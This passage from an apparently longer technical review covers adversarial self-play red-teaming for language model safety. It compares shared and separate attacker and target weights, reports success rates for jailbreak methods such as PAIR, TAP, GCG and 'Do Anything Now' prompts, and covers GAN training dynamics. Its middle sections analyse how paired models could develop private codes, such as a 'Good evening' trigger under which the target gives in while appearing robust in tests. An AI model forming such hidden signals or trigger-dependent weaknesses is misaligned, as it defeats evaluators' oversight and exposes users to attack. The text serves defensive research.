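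The argument doesn't show that the inner product is negative. The two cases above don't either, because an attacker with its own weights also drops failed attacks and repeats successful ones.

The role instructions also matter here, but La Malfa and colleagues omit them from their notation. If a model stored separate probabilities for every context, updating its behaviour as a target would not change its behaviour as an attacker, so the inner product would be zero and sharing weights would do no harm. Real networks reuse weights across contexts, so some overlap is likely, but the argument doesn't measure how far the instructions already separate the roles.

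Refusal is one place where interference seems likely, since further training as a target could make the same model a more reluctant attacker.

### What separate adapters changed

La Malfa and colleagues tested their design on Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its role prompts, training data and judge, so their work provides the closest available comparison between shared and separate weights.

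In a test of the attackers' strength, each one disguised 100 harmful requests, which then went to the same untrained base model. GPT-5.4 counted a success only if the answer gave substantive harmful help. Attackers with separate adapters succeeded on 35% of requests at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for attackers with shared weights. With 100 requests per test, gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance, but they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

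The adapter attackers also wrote much longer prompts. At 7B, they averaged 251 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 90 for the shared-weight attackers. The 7B adapter attackers tended to build an elaborate scenario around the request, while the shared-weight attackers simply reworded it. At 3B, the extra text was sometimes just stray text, such as references to an "original prompt".

They then ran a tournament in which each design's attacker faced the other design's target:

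| Attacker | Opponent | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Untrained base model | 35% | 24% |
| Separate adapters | Shared-weight target | 17% | 18% |
| Shared weights | Untrained base model | 18% | 9% |
| Shared weights | Separate-adapter target | 6% | 6% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight target is much more permissive. But the adapter attackers were already stronger against the base model, so they would probably have won the tournament even if the two targets had been equally robust.

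It is fairer to compare how much each target reduced its opponent's success rate relative to the base model. At 3B, the adapter target cut it by two thirds and the shared-weight target by about half. At 7B, the adapter target cut it by a third and the shared-weight target by a quarter. This still favours the adapters, but the targets faced different attackers, and the adapter target's reduction at 7B amounts to three attacks out of 100. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that adapters produce stronger attackers, but weak evidence that they produce stronger targets.

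The safety benchmarks test the targets more directly. These are attack success rates, so lower is better:

| Test | 3B, shared | 3B, adapters | 14B, shared | 14B, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 23.4% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 88.5% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 60.3% | 32.0% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 15.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

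The adapters' clear lead at 3B had mostly reversed by 14B. This may be because larger models are better at keeping the roles apart, so sharing weights does less harm. Another possible explanation is that Self-RedTeam retrains every weight, which may damage a small model whether or not it plays both roles. The 3B model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% under Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with adapters. Training a single adapter in both roles would help distinguish these explanations.

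Some adapter runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a long string of exclamation marks, and the larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this. It is unclear whether adapters reduce over-refusal at 7B. La Malfa and colleagues give two figures for the adapter model's compliance with harmless requests on XSTest, 88.4% and 91.5%, one below and one above the shared-weight model's 88.8%.

### AdvGame's two models

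*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports much larger gains over Self-RedTeam. On Qwen 7B, ready-made HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against AdvGame's target and 16.8% against Self-RedTeam's. On WildGuardTest, the rates were 1.2% and 22.0%. The results on Llama were more mixed. AdvGame did better on three of the four benchmarks, but "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time against its target and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam's.

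The paper also reports tests of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target model. In PAIR, a language model rewrites its prompt after each answer from the target. TAP does the same but tries several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. GCG uses the target's gradients to search for a string of characters, often meaningless, that triggers a harmful answer.

| Attack | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
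|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 37.2% | 7.2% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 40.3% | 10.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 23.4% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame was far more robust to PAIR and TAP but no better against GCG. Its attacker trains under a KL penalty that keeps its prompts readable, so training rarely exposed the target to meaningless strings.

AdvGame's safer targets also complied less often with harmless requests that look suspicious. The Qwen target complied with 94.4% of them, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam and 100% for the original model. On Llama, compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 72.8%.

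These results don't isolate the effect of separate weights, because AdvGame also changes the rewards and the optimiser. Its ablations suggest that these other changes matter a great deal, and they show that using two separate models is not enough to produce AdvGame's results. Two variants kept the separate models but resisted disguised requests from WildJailbreak less well than the full method, against which 8.5% of the requests succeeded. When the training data was generated with the latest weights instead of a running average of them, the success rate was 49.5%, higher than Self-RedTeam's 41.1%. The variant with separate scores and a different learning algorithm had a rate of 22.3%.

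### MAGIC's two models

*MAGIC* also reports large gains. On WildGuardTest's disguised requests, the attack success rate for Qwen 7B was 36.5% originally, 25.5% with Self-RedTeam and 2.3% with MAGIC. However, the Qwen3Guard classifier both supplied MAGIC's training rewards and judged this test, while Self-RedTeam's main models trained with a different judge. MAGIC's target may therefore have learned what Qwen3Guard in particular accepts.

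When GPT-4o judged adaptive attacks on HarmBench, MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was smaller. PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, while TAP succeeded 35.6% of the time against MAGIC and 40.0% against Self-RedTeam. Unlike AdvGame, MAGIC did clearly better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which succeeded 11.3% of the time against MAGIC and 22.5% against Self-RedTeam. A multi-turn attack that could try ten strategies per request still succeeded on 85.4% of requests against MAGIC and 89.9% against Self-RedTeam.

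MAGIC's ablations remove parts of the method, but none uses one model as both attacker and target. The two WildJailbreak columns below cover disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. AlpacaEval measures general answer quality.

| Qwen 7B variant | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak harmless compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
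| No attacker, plain harmful requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Attacker frozen after its initial training | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Attacker without initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 28.2% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The full method was the least safe of the trained variants on disguised harmful requests, but it stayed useful, while the variant without an attacker refused half of the harmless requests. This supports training a capable attacker alongside the target, but it doesn't show whether the two should share weights.

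### One benchmark across four papers

All four papers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The table compares their attack success rates.

| Results published with | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate weights or adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% | 48.9% | |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
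| AdvGame | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |

The judges and settings differ, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Where the experimenters kept the rewards and the judge the same, separating the roles made little difference on this test. The large improvements appear only where they also changed much else. This suggests that most of AdvGame's and MAGIC's advantage comes from something other than separating the roles, but it doesn't prove that separation is useless, because the adapters may have limited how far the target could change.

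### The case for sharing

In Self-RedTeam, the 14B model that Liu and colleagues trained jointly resisted disguised requests much better than the one they trained on fixed attacks. This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the self-consistency argument. If the two roles made each other mediocre, training against the model's own attacks should be no better than training on a fixed set.

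The gains also carried over to attack methods that the model had not trained against. In tests scored by a judge that was not part of the training, PAIR's success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of AutoDAN, which optimises its prompts automatically, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. A shared-weight attacker may be weaker than it could be, but training against it still makes the target more robust.

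Sharing weights also keeps memory use low. Liu and colleagues report that self-play needs no more GPU memory than training the target alone on fixed attacks, though it takes 44% to 48% longer. With the additional supervised training, the difference in time disappears. Training two full models requires memory for two sets of trainable weights, but adapters avoid most of that extra memory. La Malfa and colleagues used them to train their 14B model in five hours on three GPUs.

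La Malfa and colleagues credit shared weights with better stability, though their collapsed adapter runs show that separate weights don't guarantee it. But sharing weights means the attacker and target must start from the same model. With separate models, a developer can use an abliterated model as the attacker and keep the target's existing safety training. A developer who uses one model for both roles has to accept an attacker that tends to refuse or start the target without its safeguards. Liu and colleagues tried the second option on Llama. Self-play cut the success rate of disguised requests from 99.1% to 24.0%, but compliance with suspicious-looking harmless requests fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

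Sharing weights also affects what the developer releases. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted to do so is necessarily unsafe as a target. That seems too strong, because disguising a harmful request is a different skill from fulfilling it, and Self-RedTeam's targets did become safer. But a user who gave the released model the attacker's instructions might get a trained attacker. With separate models or adapters, the developer can release only the target.

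## Preventing private codes between the two models

Even with separate weights, the attacker and target influence each other through the messages they exchange. If both get more reward when they interpret each other's messages correctly, training can give words meanings that only these two models use.

A private code can develop between the two models only if they share some reward, their messages have room for more information than the task requires, and training reinforces any convention that works, however arbitrary.

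### Agents that invent a code

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained small networks on games that required communication. In one game, two players each see a handwritten digit and have to guess the other's. They share the reward and can exchange only four useful bits, which have no meaning at the start. The successful players learned a binary code for the digits. Many other codes would have earned the same reward, so an outsider could not have worked out which one they used from the rules of the game.

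The players learned this code only when gradients could pass through the messages. The method that allows this, DIAL, uses real numbers as messages during training. It calculates how a small change in a message would change the receiver's error, then adjusts the sender accordingly. The alternative, RIAL, trains the sender by trial and error from the reward alone, and it failed at the digit game.

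A simpler game shows why trial and error is slow. The sender sees one random bit and the receiver sees another, and the receiver must choose an action that is correct only for that combination of bits. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, either message earns the same average reward, so the sender can't learn from the reward which one to send. A gradient through the message also depends on the receiver's bit and action, so it can start the learning.

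RIAL can still produce codes in easier games. In a riddle about prisoners who communicate through a light switch, it found an optimal strategy for three players. With four players and separate weights, it did no better than players who couldn't communicate. Sharing weights sped up learning with both methods, which suggests a single model playing both attacker and target could develop a code more easily than two separate models.

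### Hidden information in ordinary-looking images

A code can also go undetected by a judge that checks whether messages look normal. CycleGAN trains two networks to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps. Other networks check that the results look realistic, and a reconstruction loss penalizes differences between the original photograph and the one produced by translating it into a map and back.

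In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The first network turned it into a map that showed the roof as plain grey, yet the second network reconstructed the photograph with every dot in the right place. The first network had encoded the details in faint variations between the map's pixels, and the second had learned to decode them.

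A map leaves out much of what a photograph contains, so a map with no hidden information could not have achieved a low reconstruction loss. Both networks were trained to reduce this loss, and the checks on realism did not penalise the faint pattern.

The code was fragile. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the code. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, because the code was hidden in the fine detail.

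The second network also became easier to manipulate as training went on. Chu and colleagues could make it produce a photograph of their choice with smaller and smaller changes to a map. A target that learned to read its attacker's code could likewise become more sensitive to details it should ignore.

### Drift away from ordinary language

Language models already share a language, so they can develop a code by changing how they use existing words. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The two negotiators valued the items differently, but both scored zero if they recorded different deals, so both benefited from being understood.

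When Lewis and colleagues updated both negotiators, the messages diverged from human language. So they froze one and trained the other against it, with one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. This kept the language close to the original. The trained model beat its frozen partner by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0.

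Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift more directly in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model earned more reward when the second gave the correct German sentence a higher probability, whatever the English looked like. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, so higher is better.

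| Training | French to English | French to German, via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First translator frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both trained, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both trained, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both models improved the German, but the English got worse. In one run, the first translator wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the reference had "child". The second could still produce the German for "child", although nothing in the training data linked "punk" to "child".

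Most of the improvement in German did not depend on this drift, since the system gained about six points with the first translator frozen and eight with both trained. The version with both extra rewards produced the best German, so in this case the drift did not serve the task well.

The closest recent evidence from language models is less direct. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small models separately on school mathematics, with five runs for each model and training method, and tested whether other runs of the same model could guess a run's answer from part of its reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reinforcement learning was harder for other runs to follow than reasoning learned from worked examples. For Qwen, it was easier, probably because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to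 stop after answering.

These models had no partner to share a code with, so odd language in joint training doesn't prove that the two models have a private code. But the result suggests that runs with the same starting model and data can develop different habits.

Models can also agree on conventions during a conversation, without any change to their weights. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models were bad at this, while models trained for it used shorter and more consistent messages as a game went on. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that both groups form conventions, but not with each other. This matters for red teaming mainly when an attack takes several turns, because models can't agree on a convention in a single message.

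### Keeping messages checkable

Prover-verifier games are designed to produce messages that a model can check without trusting the sender. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a verifier has to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. A prover sends it evidence and gets more reward when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is the correct answer.

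The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies matters. Suppose the prover must choose first, and half the correct answers are yes. The prover's loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best choice is always *p* = 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages reveal the answer, *p* might be 0.99 for half the questions and 0.01 for the other half, for an average loss of 2.3. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, a strategy that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

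If the verifier commits to a rule first, before seeing the question, it can choose to accept only valid proofs. The prover's best response is then to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. If both choose at the same time, these strategies are still an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores every message.

Anil and colleagues also trained a prover and verifier that always had the same goal, then froze the verifier and trained the prover to persuade it of false claims. The verifier, which had never needed to check anything in training, accepted every false claim. A verifier trained against a prover that always argued for "yes" accepted none.

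In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible. They then trained one model in two roles, a helpful prover rewarded for convincing correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover rewarded for convincing incorrect ones. A smaller verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Over successive rounds, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work.

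The sneaky prover makes it harder for the verifier to rely on a private sign of honesty. If the verifier trusts solutions that open with a certain phrase, the sneaky prover can earn reward by using the same phrase. In a flawed pilot study, Kirchner and colleagues found no significant improvement in human judgement when the prover had no separate roles and its only goal was to convince the verifier.

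However, a misleading prover alone is not enough. Under one version of the rewards, the two roles wrote in such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier may have learned to recognise these styles instead of checking the mathematics. When another version gave a reward of −1 to every solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not it was correct, the roles became hard to distinguish in later rounds.

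### When an attacker and target have a reason to signal

If the attacker's reward is always the exact opposite of the target's, a private code cannot benefit both models. The attacker would learn to drop any phrase that warned the target of an attack, because the warning would lower the attacker's reward. The target would likewise learn to ignore any phrase that made it give in. The target can still learn to recognise its attacker's style, but that is co-adaptation rather than a code that benefits both.

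A shared bonus can change this, as can a fooled judge that rewards both models for the same exchange. In the earlier example of such a judge, a token attack on a lazy target earned both models 0.7. Suppose the attacker now opens its token attacks with "Good evening", and the target is lazy only when it sees those words. The attacker's choices are:

| Attack | Target's behaviour | Attacker's reward | Target's reward |
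|---|---|---|---|
| Token attack with "Good evening" | Lazy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Real probe with "Good evening" | Lazy | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Real probe without it | Robust | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Token attack without it | Robust | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The attacker does best with the first option, and the target would get only 0.2 from it by being robust. Neither model gains by changing only its own strategy, so the code is stable.

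Without a code, token attacks were worthwhile only if the target was lazy more than half the time. If the two models use "Good evening" as a code, the target only has to be lazy after that greeting and can resist everything else. It would look robust in tests without the greeting, but a stranger who began a real attack with "Good evening" would have a much better chance of success.

Sharing weights gives the attacker and target no incentive to form a private code, but one could arise by accident because training in one role can also change behavior in the other.

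### Blocking gradients and limiting drift

The simplest safeguard is to block gradients from passing through the message. Training on ordinary text usually does this already, because each model learns from rewards for its own output. A developer who replaces the text with continuous vectors would lose the protection. The safeguard slows the formation of private codes but does not prevent them. RIAL players formed a code without such gradients, and Lee and colleagues' first translator also drifted while learning from reward alone.

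A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model discourages unusual wording. In the "Good evening" example, the attacker gains 0.6 by using the code instead of a real probe without the greeting. If the reference model opens with that greeting one time in 1,000, always using it incurs a penalty of about 6.9β, which removes the gain only if β is above about 0.09. If the reference model uses the greeting one time in ten, the penalty is 2.3β, and β must exceed 0.26.

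The codes that incur the smallest penalty use common phrases. A penalty strong enough to prevent these codes might also stop the attacker from learning useful attacks. However, a common phrase is more likely to turn up in ordinary tests and expose the weakness.

The choice of reference model matters too. Lee and colleagues' reward for fluent English resembles part of a KL penalty, but their language model scored the English without the French source as input, so it could reward a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. A penalty relative to the original translator should protect meaning better, because it would compare "punk" with what that translator would produce for the same French sentence.

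A weak penalty may do little. Kirchner and colleagues used one, and the model trained only for correctness still became unintelligible.

Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This objection to KL penalties is weaker than it sounds, because their measure of drift becomes infinite when a model completely rules out answers that people might give. A model that always gave the best answer in plain English would therefore count as having drifted infinitely far. The theorem also doesn't establish how much reward a model would lose under a particular limit. In practice, the effect varies. Sullivan and Koller cite a case where penalising mixed languages reduced a reasoning model's performance, while Lee and colleagues' constraints improved the final translations.

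### Adding noise or rewording messages

Noise can destroy a code that depends on fine detail, as it did with CycleGAN, but models trained with noise throughout can learn a code that survives it. Foerster and colleagues found that adding noise to the messages between their DIAL players was essential for success. The noise pushed the messages towards two clearly separate values, which the players could later send as a 0 or a 1. Strong noise limited each message to about one reliable bit, but one bit is enough to distinguish a token attack from a real one.

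For text, a fixed third model could reword each attack before the target reads it. This would often remove a code that relies on a particular greeting, but it would not remove one based on the subject of the message, because rewording preserves meaning. Smooth noise had the same weakness with CycleGAN.

Rewording every attack would also leave the target without practice against attacks that depend on exact wording, such as the strings that GCG finds. A reasonable compromise would be to reword some training attacks and leave the rest unchanged for comparison. If rewording changes the results much more with the trained target than with an untrained one, the two models may have come to depend on particular words. That dependence could be a code or ordinary overfitting, so someone would still have to read the exchanges.

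### Resetting models and changing partners

Periodic resets remove conventions stored in the weights. Kirchner and colleagues restarted the prover and verifier from their original weights in every round and carried over only examples from earlier provers, which they used to train the next verifier. They didn't compare this with training that continued from the previous weights, so the benefit of the resets is unknown. A convention could also return if the original weights make it likely or the saved examples contain it. After each reset, the models must also relearn useful skills, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

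Changing partners makes a code between two particular models less useful, but if all the partners train together, the whole group can adopt the same code. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a population of players for the cooperative card game Hanabi, and those players still coordinated badly with players from other training runs. At least some partners probably have to come from separate runs to break a shared code.

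### Other-play

Hu and colleagues had more success with other-play, which discourages conventions based on arbitrary choices. They explain it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Players who train together can settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 every time. But players from separate runs may have settled on different levers. If each is equally likely to have chosen any of the nine, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

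Other-play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for one player during training. The players can then no longer agree on a particular one of them, but the 0.9 lever stays recognisable because its payoff is different. If both players choose it with probability *p* and otherwise choose one of the nine, their average reward is

0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9.

This is 0.11 when *p* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *p* is 1. Other-play therefore favours the lever that pays slightly less but that a stranger trained in the same way would also choose. Hu and colleagues' players learned to choose it and coordinated with players from other runs.

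In Hanabi, players give each other hints about the colours and numbers of their cards. The rules treat all colours alike, so Hu and colleagues randomly swapped the colours during training, a method they called other-play. With their basic learning method, pairs from separate runs averaged 2.5 out of 25 without other-play and 15.3 with it. Partners from the same run scored about 24 either way.

Some private conventions survived colour swapping. One player used a hint about *any* colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, so the meaning did not depend on which colour the player named. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) also describes the original argument that other-play is optimal as informal.

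A red-teaming version could randomly swap greetings, names or formatting between what the attacker writes and what the target reads. If "Good evening" sometimes arrived as "Hello", a code based on that particular greeting would stop working reliably, but one based on the presence of any greeting would still work, like the colour hints in Hanabi. The method also needs swaps that leave the task unchanged. These are easy to find for levers and card colours but much harder in language, where replacing a name or a greeting can change how convincing an attack is.

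## Choosing update rules that neither cycle nor collapse

Joint training can go wrong even when the rewards are opposed, the judge is accurate and the models have no private code. Each update improves a model against its partner's current behaviour, but the partner changes too, so both models can keep making such improvements without getting closer to an equilibrium.

### A game that goes in circles

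Suppose the attacker in the PIN game can use only two kinds of attack, stories and riddles. Let *y* be how strongly it favours stories over riddles, and let *x* be how much weaker the target is against stories than against riddles. Negative values mean the reverse. The attacker gains *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, and the target loses the same amount. The attacker changes *y* to raise *f*, while the target changes *x* to lower it. At the only equilibrium, (0, 0), the target resists both kinds of attack equally well and the attacker uses them equally often.

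If both players update simultaneously with step size η, *x* becomes *x* − η*y* and *y* becomes *y* + η*x*. When we square the new values and add them, the *xy* terms cancel, which leaves (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²). Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η².

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and training starts at (1, 0), where the target is weaker against stories and the attacker has no preference. The attacker turns to stories. The target fixes that weakness but overshoots and becomes weaker against riddles, so the attacker turns to riddles. The squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, so after 100 steps the distance has grown from 1 to about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this spiral but can't reverse it, because the growth factor, 1 + η², is always greater than 1.

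Alternating updates, in which the attacker responds to the target's new position, stop the growth. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that the players then stay within a bounded region but never reach the equilibrium. In this example, *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy* never changes, so the players follow a closed loop around the equilibrium, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03. Extra updates for one side don't lead to convergence either. With 50 attacker steps for each target step, the players would still follow a loop, and with more than 400 they would diverge.

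### Looking ahead and averaging

The extragradient method makes each player anticipate the other's move. Both players compute a tentative step, calculate the slopes at the point it leads to, and then use those slopes to step from where they started. From (1, 0), the tentative step leads to (1, 0.1). Using the slopes there, the players move from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 here.

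This needs two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic methods need only one because they use the previous gradient to predict the next, so each player moves along twice its current gradient minus its previous one.

| Update rule | Gradient calculations per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | 1.02 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |

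Another option is to leave the players' path unchanged and use the average of all the points they have visited as the final answer. After 100 alternating steps, the average is only 0.19 from the equilibrium, because opposite sides of the loop cancel out. Gidel and colleagues prove that the average eventually diverges as well when the steps are simultaneous.

The gains are smaller outside such simple games. When Gidel and colleagues applied these techniques to an image generator, two standard quality scores improved by 4–6%. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025), an optimistic method came very close to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but made no measurable progress in a version with 100 strategies.

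### Why image generators circle

Most of the evidence on these problems comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real images by scoring how real each one looks. The generator learns to raise its images' scores.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to two parameters. All the real data sit at zero, the generator produces a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line with an adjustable slope. The two parameters circle the equilibrium even with infinitely small steps, because the discriminator's slope gets steeper as the generator approaches zero. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches zero, so it pushes the generator past zero to the other side.

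Their remedy is to penalise steep slopes. In the *xy* game, the equivalent is to subtract (γ/2)*y*² from the attacker's reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. For moderate values of γ, simultaneous steps then multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² − ηγ on average, so the spiral turns inward once γ exceeds η.

For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalizing the discriminator's gradient, at either real or generated images, makes training converge if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Without the penalty, training may cycle forever when the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible images, as photographs probably do. Two popular variants, WGAN and WGAN-GP, can also fail to converge. In larger experiments with photographs, training quickly collapsed without the penalty but was stable with it.

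### Mode collapse and two remedies

While the discriminator is fixed, the generator's best response is to produce only the image that scores highest. Each update therefore moves the generator part of the way towards a single output, which is called mode collapse. Collapse can combine with cycling, because the discriminator then learns to reject that output and the generator moves on to another.

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a standard GAN on data that formed eight clusters in a ring. The GAN produced one cluster at a time and moved around the ring without ever covering all eight at once.

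Their remedy, called unrolling, updates the generator based on how the discriminator would respond. The algorithm simulates several discriminator updates and calculates how a change in the generator would alter the outcome. Concentrating on one output then helps the generator less, because the simulated discriminator has already begun to reject that output. Giving the discriminator several real updates first doesn't have this effect, because the generator's update would still treat the resulting discriminator as fixed. With ten simulated updates, the generator's outputs quickly spread over the whole ring.

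*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simpler remedy called packing, in which the discriminator receives several samples at once, either all real or all generated, and scores them together. Two random points from the ring belong to the same cluster only one time in eight, whereas two points from a collapsed generator always do, so the discriminator can detect the repetition whichever cluster the generator has moved to. Packs of two raised the average number of clusters found on the ring from 6.3 to 7.9. On a grid of 25 clusters, packs of four raised it from 17.3 to 24.8.

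Both groups also used images that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows the average number of combinations the generators produced when the discriminator was a quarter or half the generator's size.

| Method | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN, Metz and colleagues | 31 | 628 |
| Unrolling, 1 step | 65 | 524 |
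| Unrolling, 5 steps | 236 | 732 |
| Unrolling, 10 steps | 327 | 817 |
| Standard GAN, Lin and colleagues | 79 | 488 |
| Packs of two | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of four | 667 | 820 |

Lin and colleagues trained their models five times as long as Metz and colleagues did, but their standard GAN had the same extra training and still missed most combinations. Packing therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. It clearly did better than unrolling when both used the smaller discriminator, and about as well when both used the larger one.

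Discriminator size mattered at least as much as either remedy. Doubling it took Metz and colleagues' standard GAN from 31 combinations to 628, which was more than the smaller discriminator achieved with ten steps of unrolling. A weak opponent can apparently cause collapse that looks like a fault in the update rule.

### Newer GAN methods

Later work relies more on penalties and changes to the loss than on simulating the opponent. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) compared a gradient-based regularisation term with ten-step unrolling on the ring of clusters. The regularised generator spread over all the clusters at once, while the unrolled one covered a few first and then gradually the rest.

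*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combined gradient penalties with a paired loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. With an ordinary loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. The paired loss in effect keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't leave out whole groups of them.

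In the three-digit test, the paired loss with penalties on both real and generated images recovered all 1,000 combinations. The ordinary loss with the same two penalties was stable but recovered only 693. With a penalty on real images alone, training diverged early under either loss. This is consistent with Mescheder and colleagues' theorem, which applies only near an equilibrium. Early in training, the discriminator's gradient can explode on generated images even if the penalty keeps it small on real ones.

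Stability and variety need separate checks, since training can converge smoothly while the generator misses almost a third of the data. The combined method also let Huang and colleagues drop many of the tricks that earlier GANs relied on. Their model, R3GAN, beat the widely used StyleGAN2 on several image datasets, and *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate embryo images.

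### What carries over to language models

The comparison with GANs in *Learning to Attack and Defend* has limits. A GAN's generator receives a gradient that shows how changing each pixel would affect its score. Text consists of discrete words, and the usual training methods pass no gradient between the two language models. The attacker's only training signal is that one attack earned more reward than another. Mescheder and colleagues' penalty therefore has no direct equivalent, and unrolling would require simulating updates to a very large model and estimating their effects from sampled text.

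Red teaming also differs from GAN training in that the judge is separate from the opponent. A GAN's discriminator fills both roles, so updating it changes the score of an unchanged image. In red teaming, the judge usually stays fixed, and an attack loses value only when the target learns to resist it. A GAN's generator also has to match the variety of the real images it trains on. Red teaming has no equivalent of those images, so an attacker can maximise its reward by repeating one successful attack.

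Another difference is that GAN developers usually want to keep the generator, which corresponds to the attacker. Their experiments therefore provide more evidence about the variety of attacks than about the robustness of the target.

The *xy* game may exaggerate the risk of cycling, because it assumes that the target can resist riddles better only by resisting stories less well. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (AdvGame) analyses an idealised target that can learn the best answer to every prompt separately. That answer doesn't depend on which prompts the attacker uses, so changes in the attacker's prompts wouldn't make this target cycle.

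Real targets fall short of this ideal in two ways. They use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of attack can damage resistance to another. They also receive only the attacker's wording, and the same wording could carry a harmful request or a harmless one. The best answer then depends on how often the attacker sends each. A target might become strict after many disguised harmful requests, then lenient after many harmless ones that look suspicious. Anyone looking for cycles should therefore track over-refusal as well as the attack success rate.

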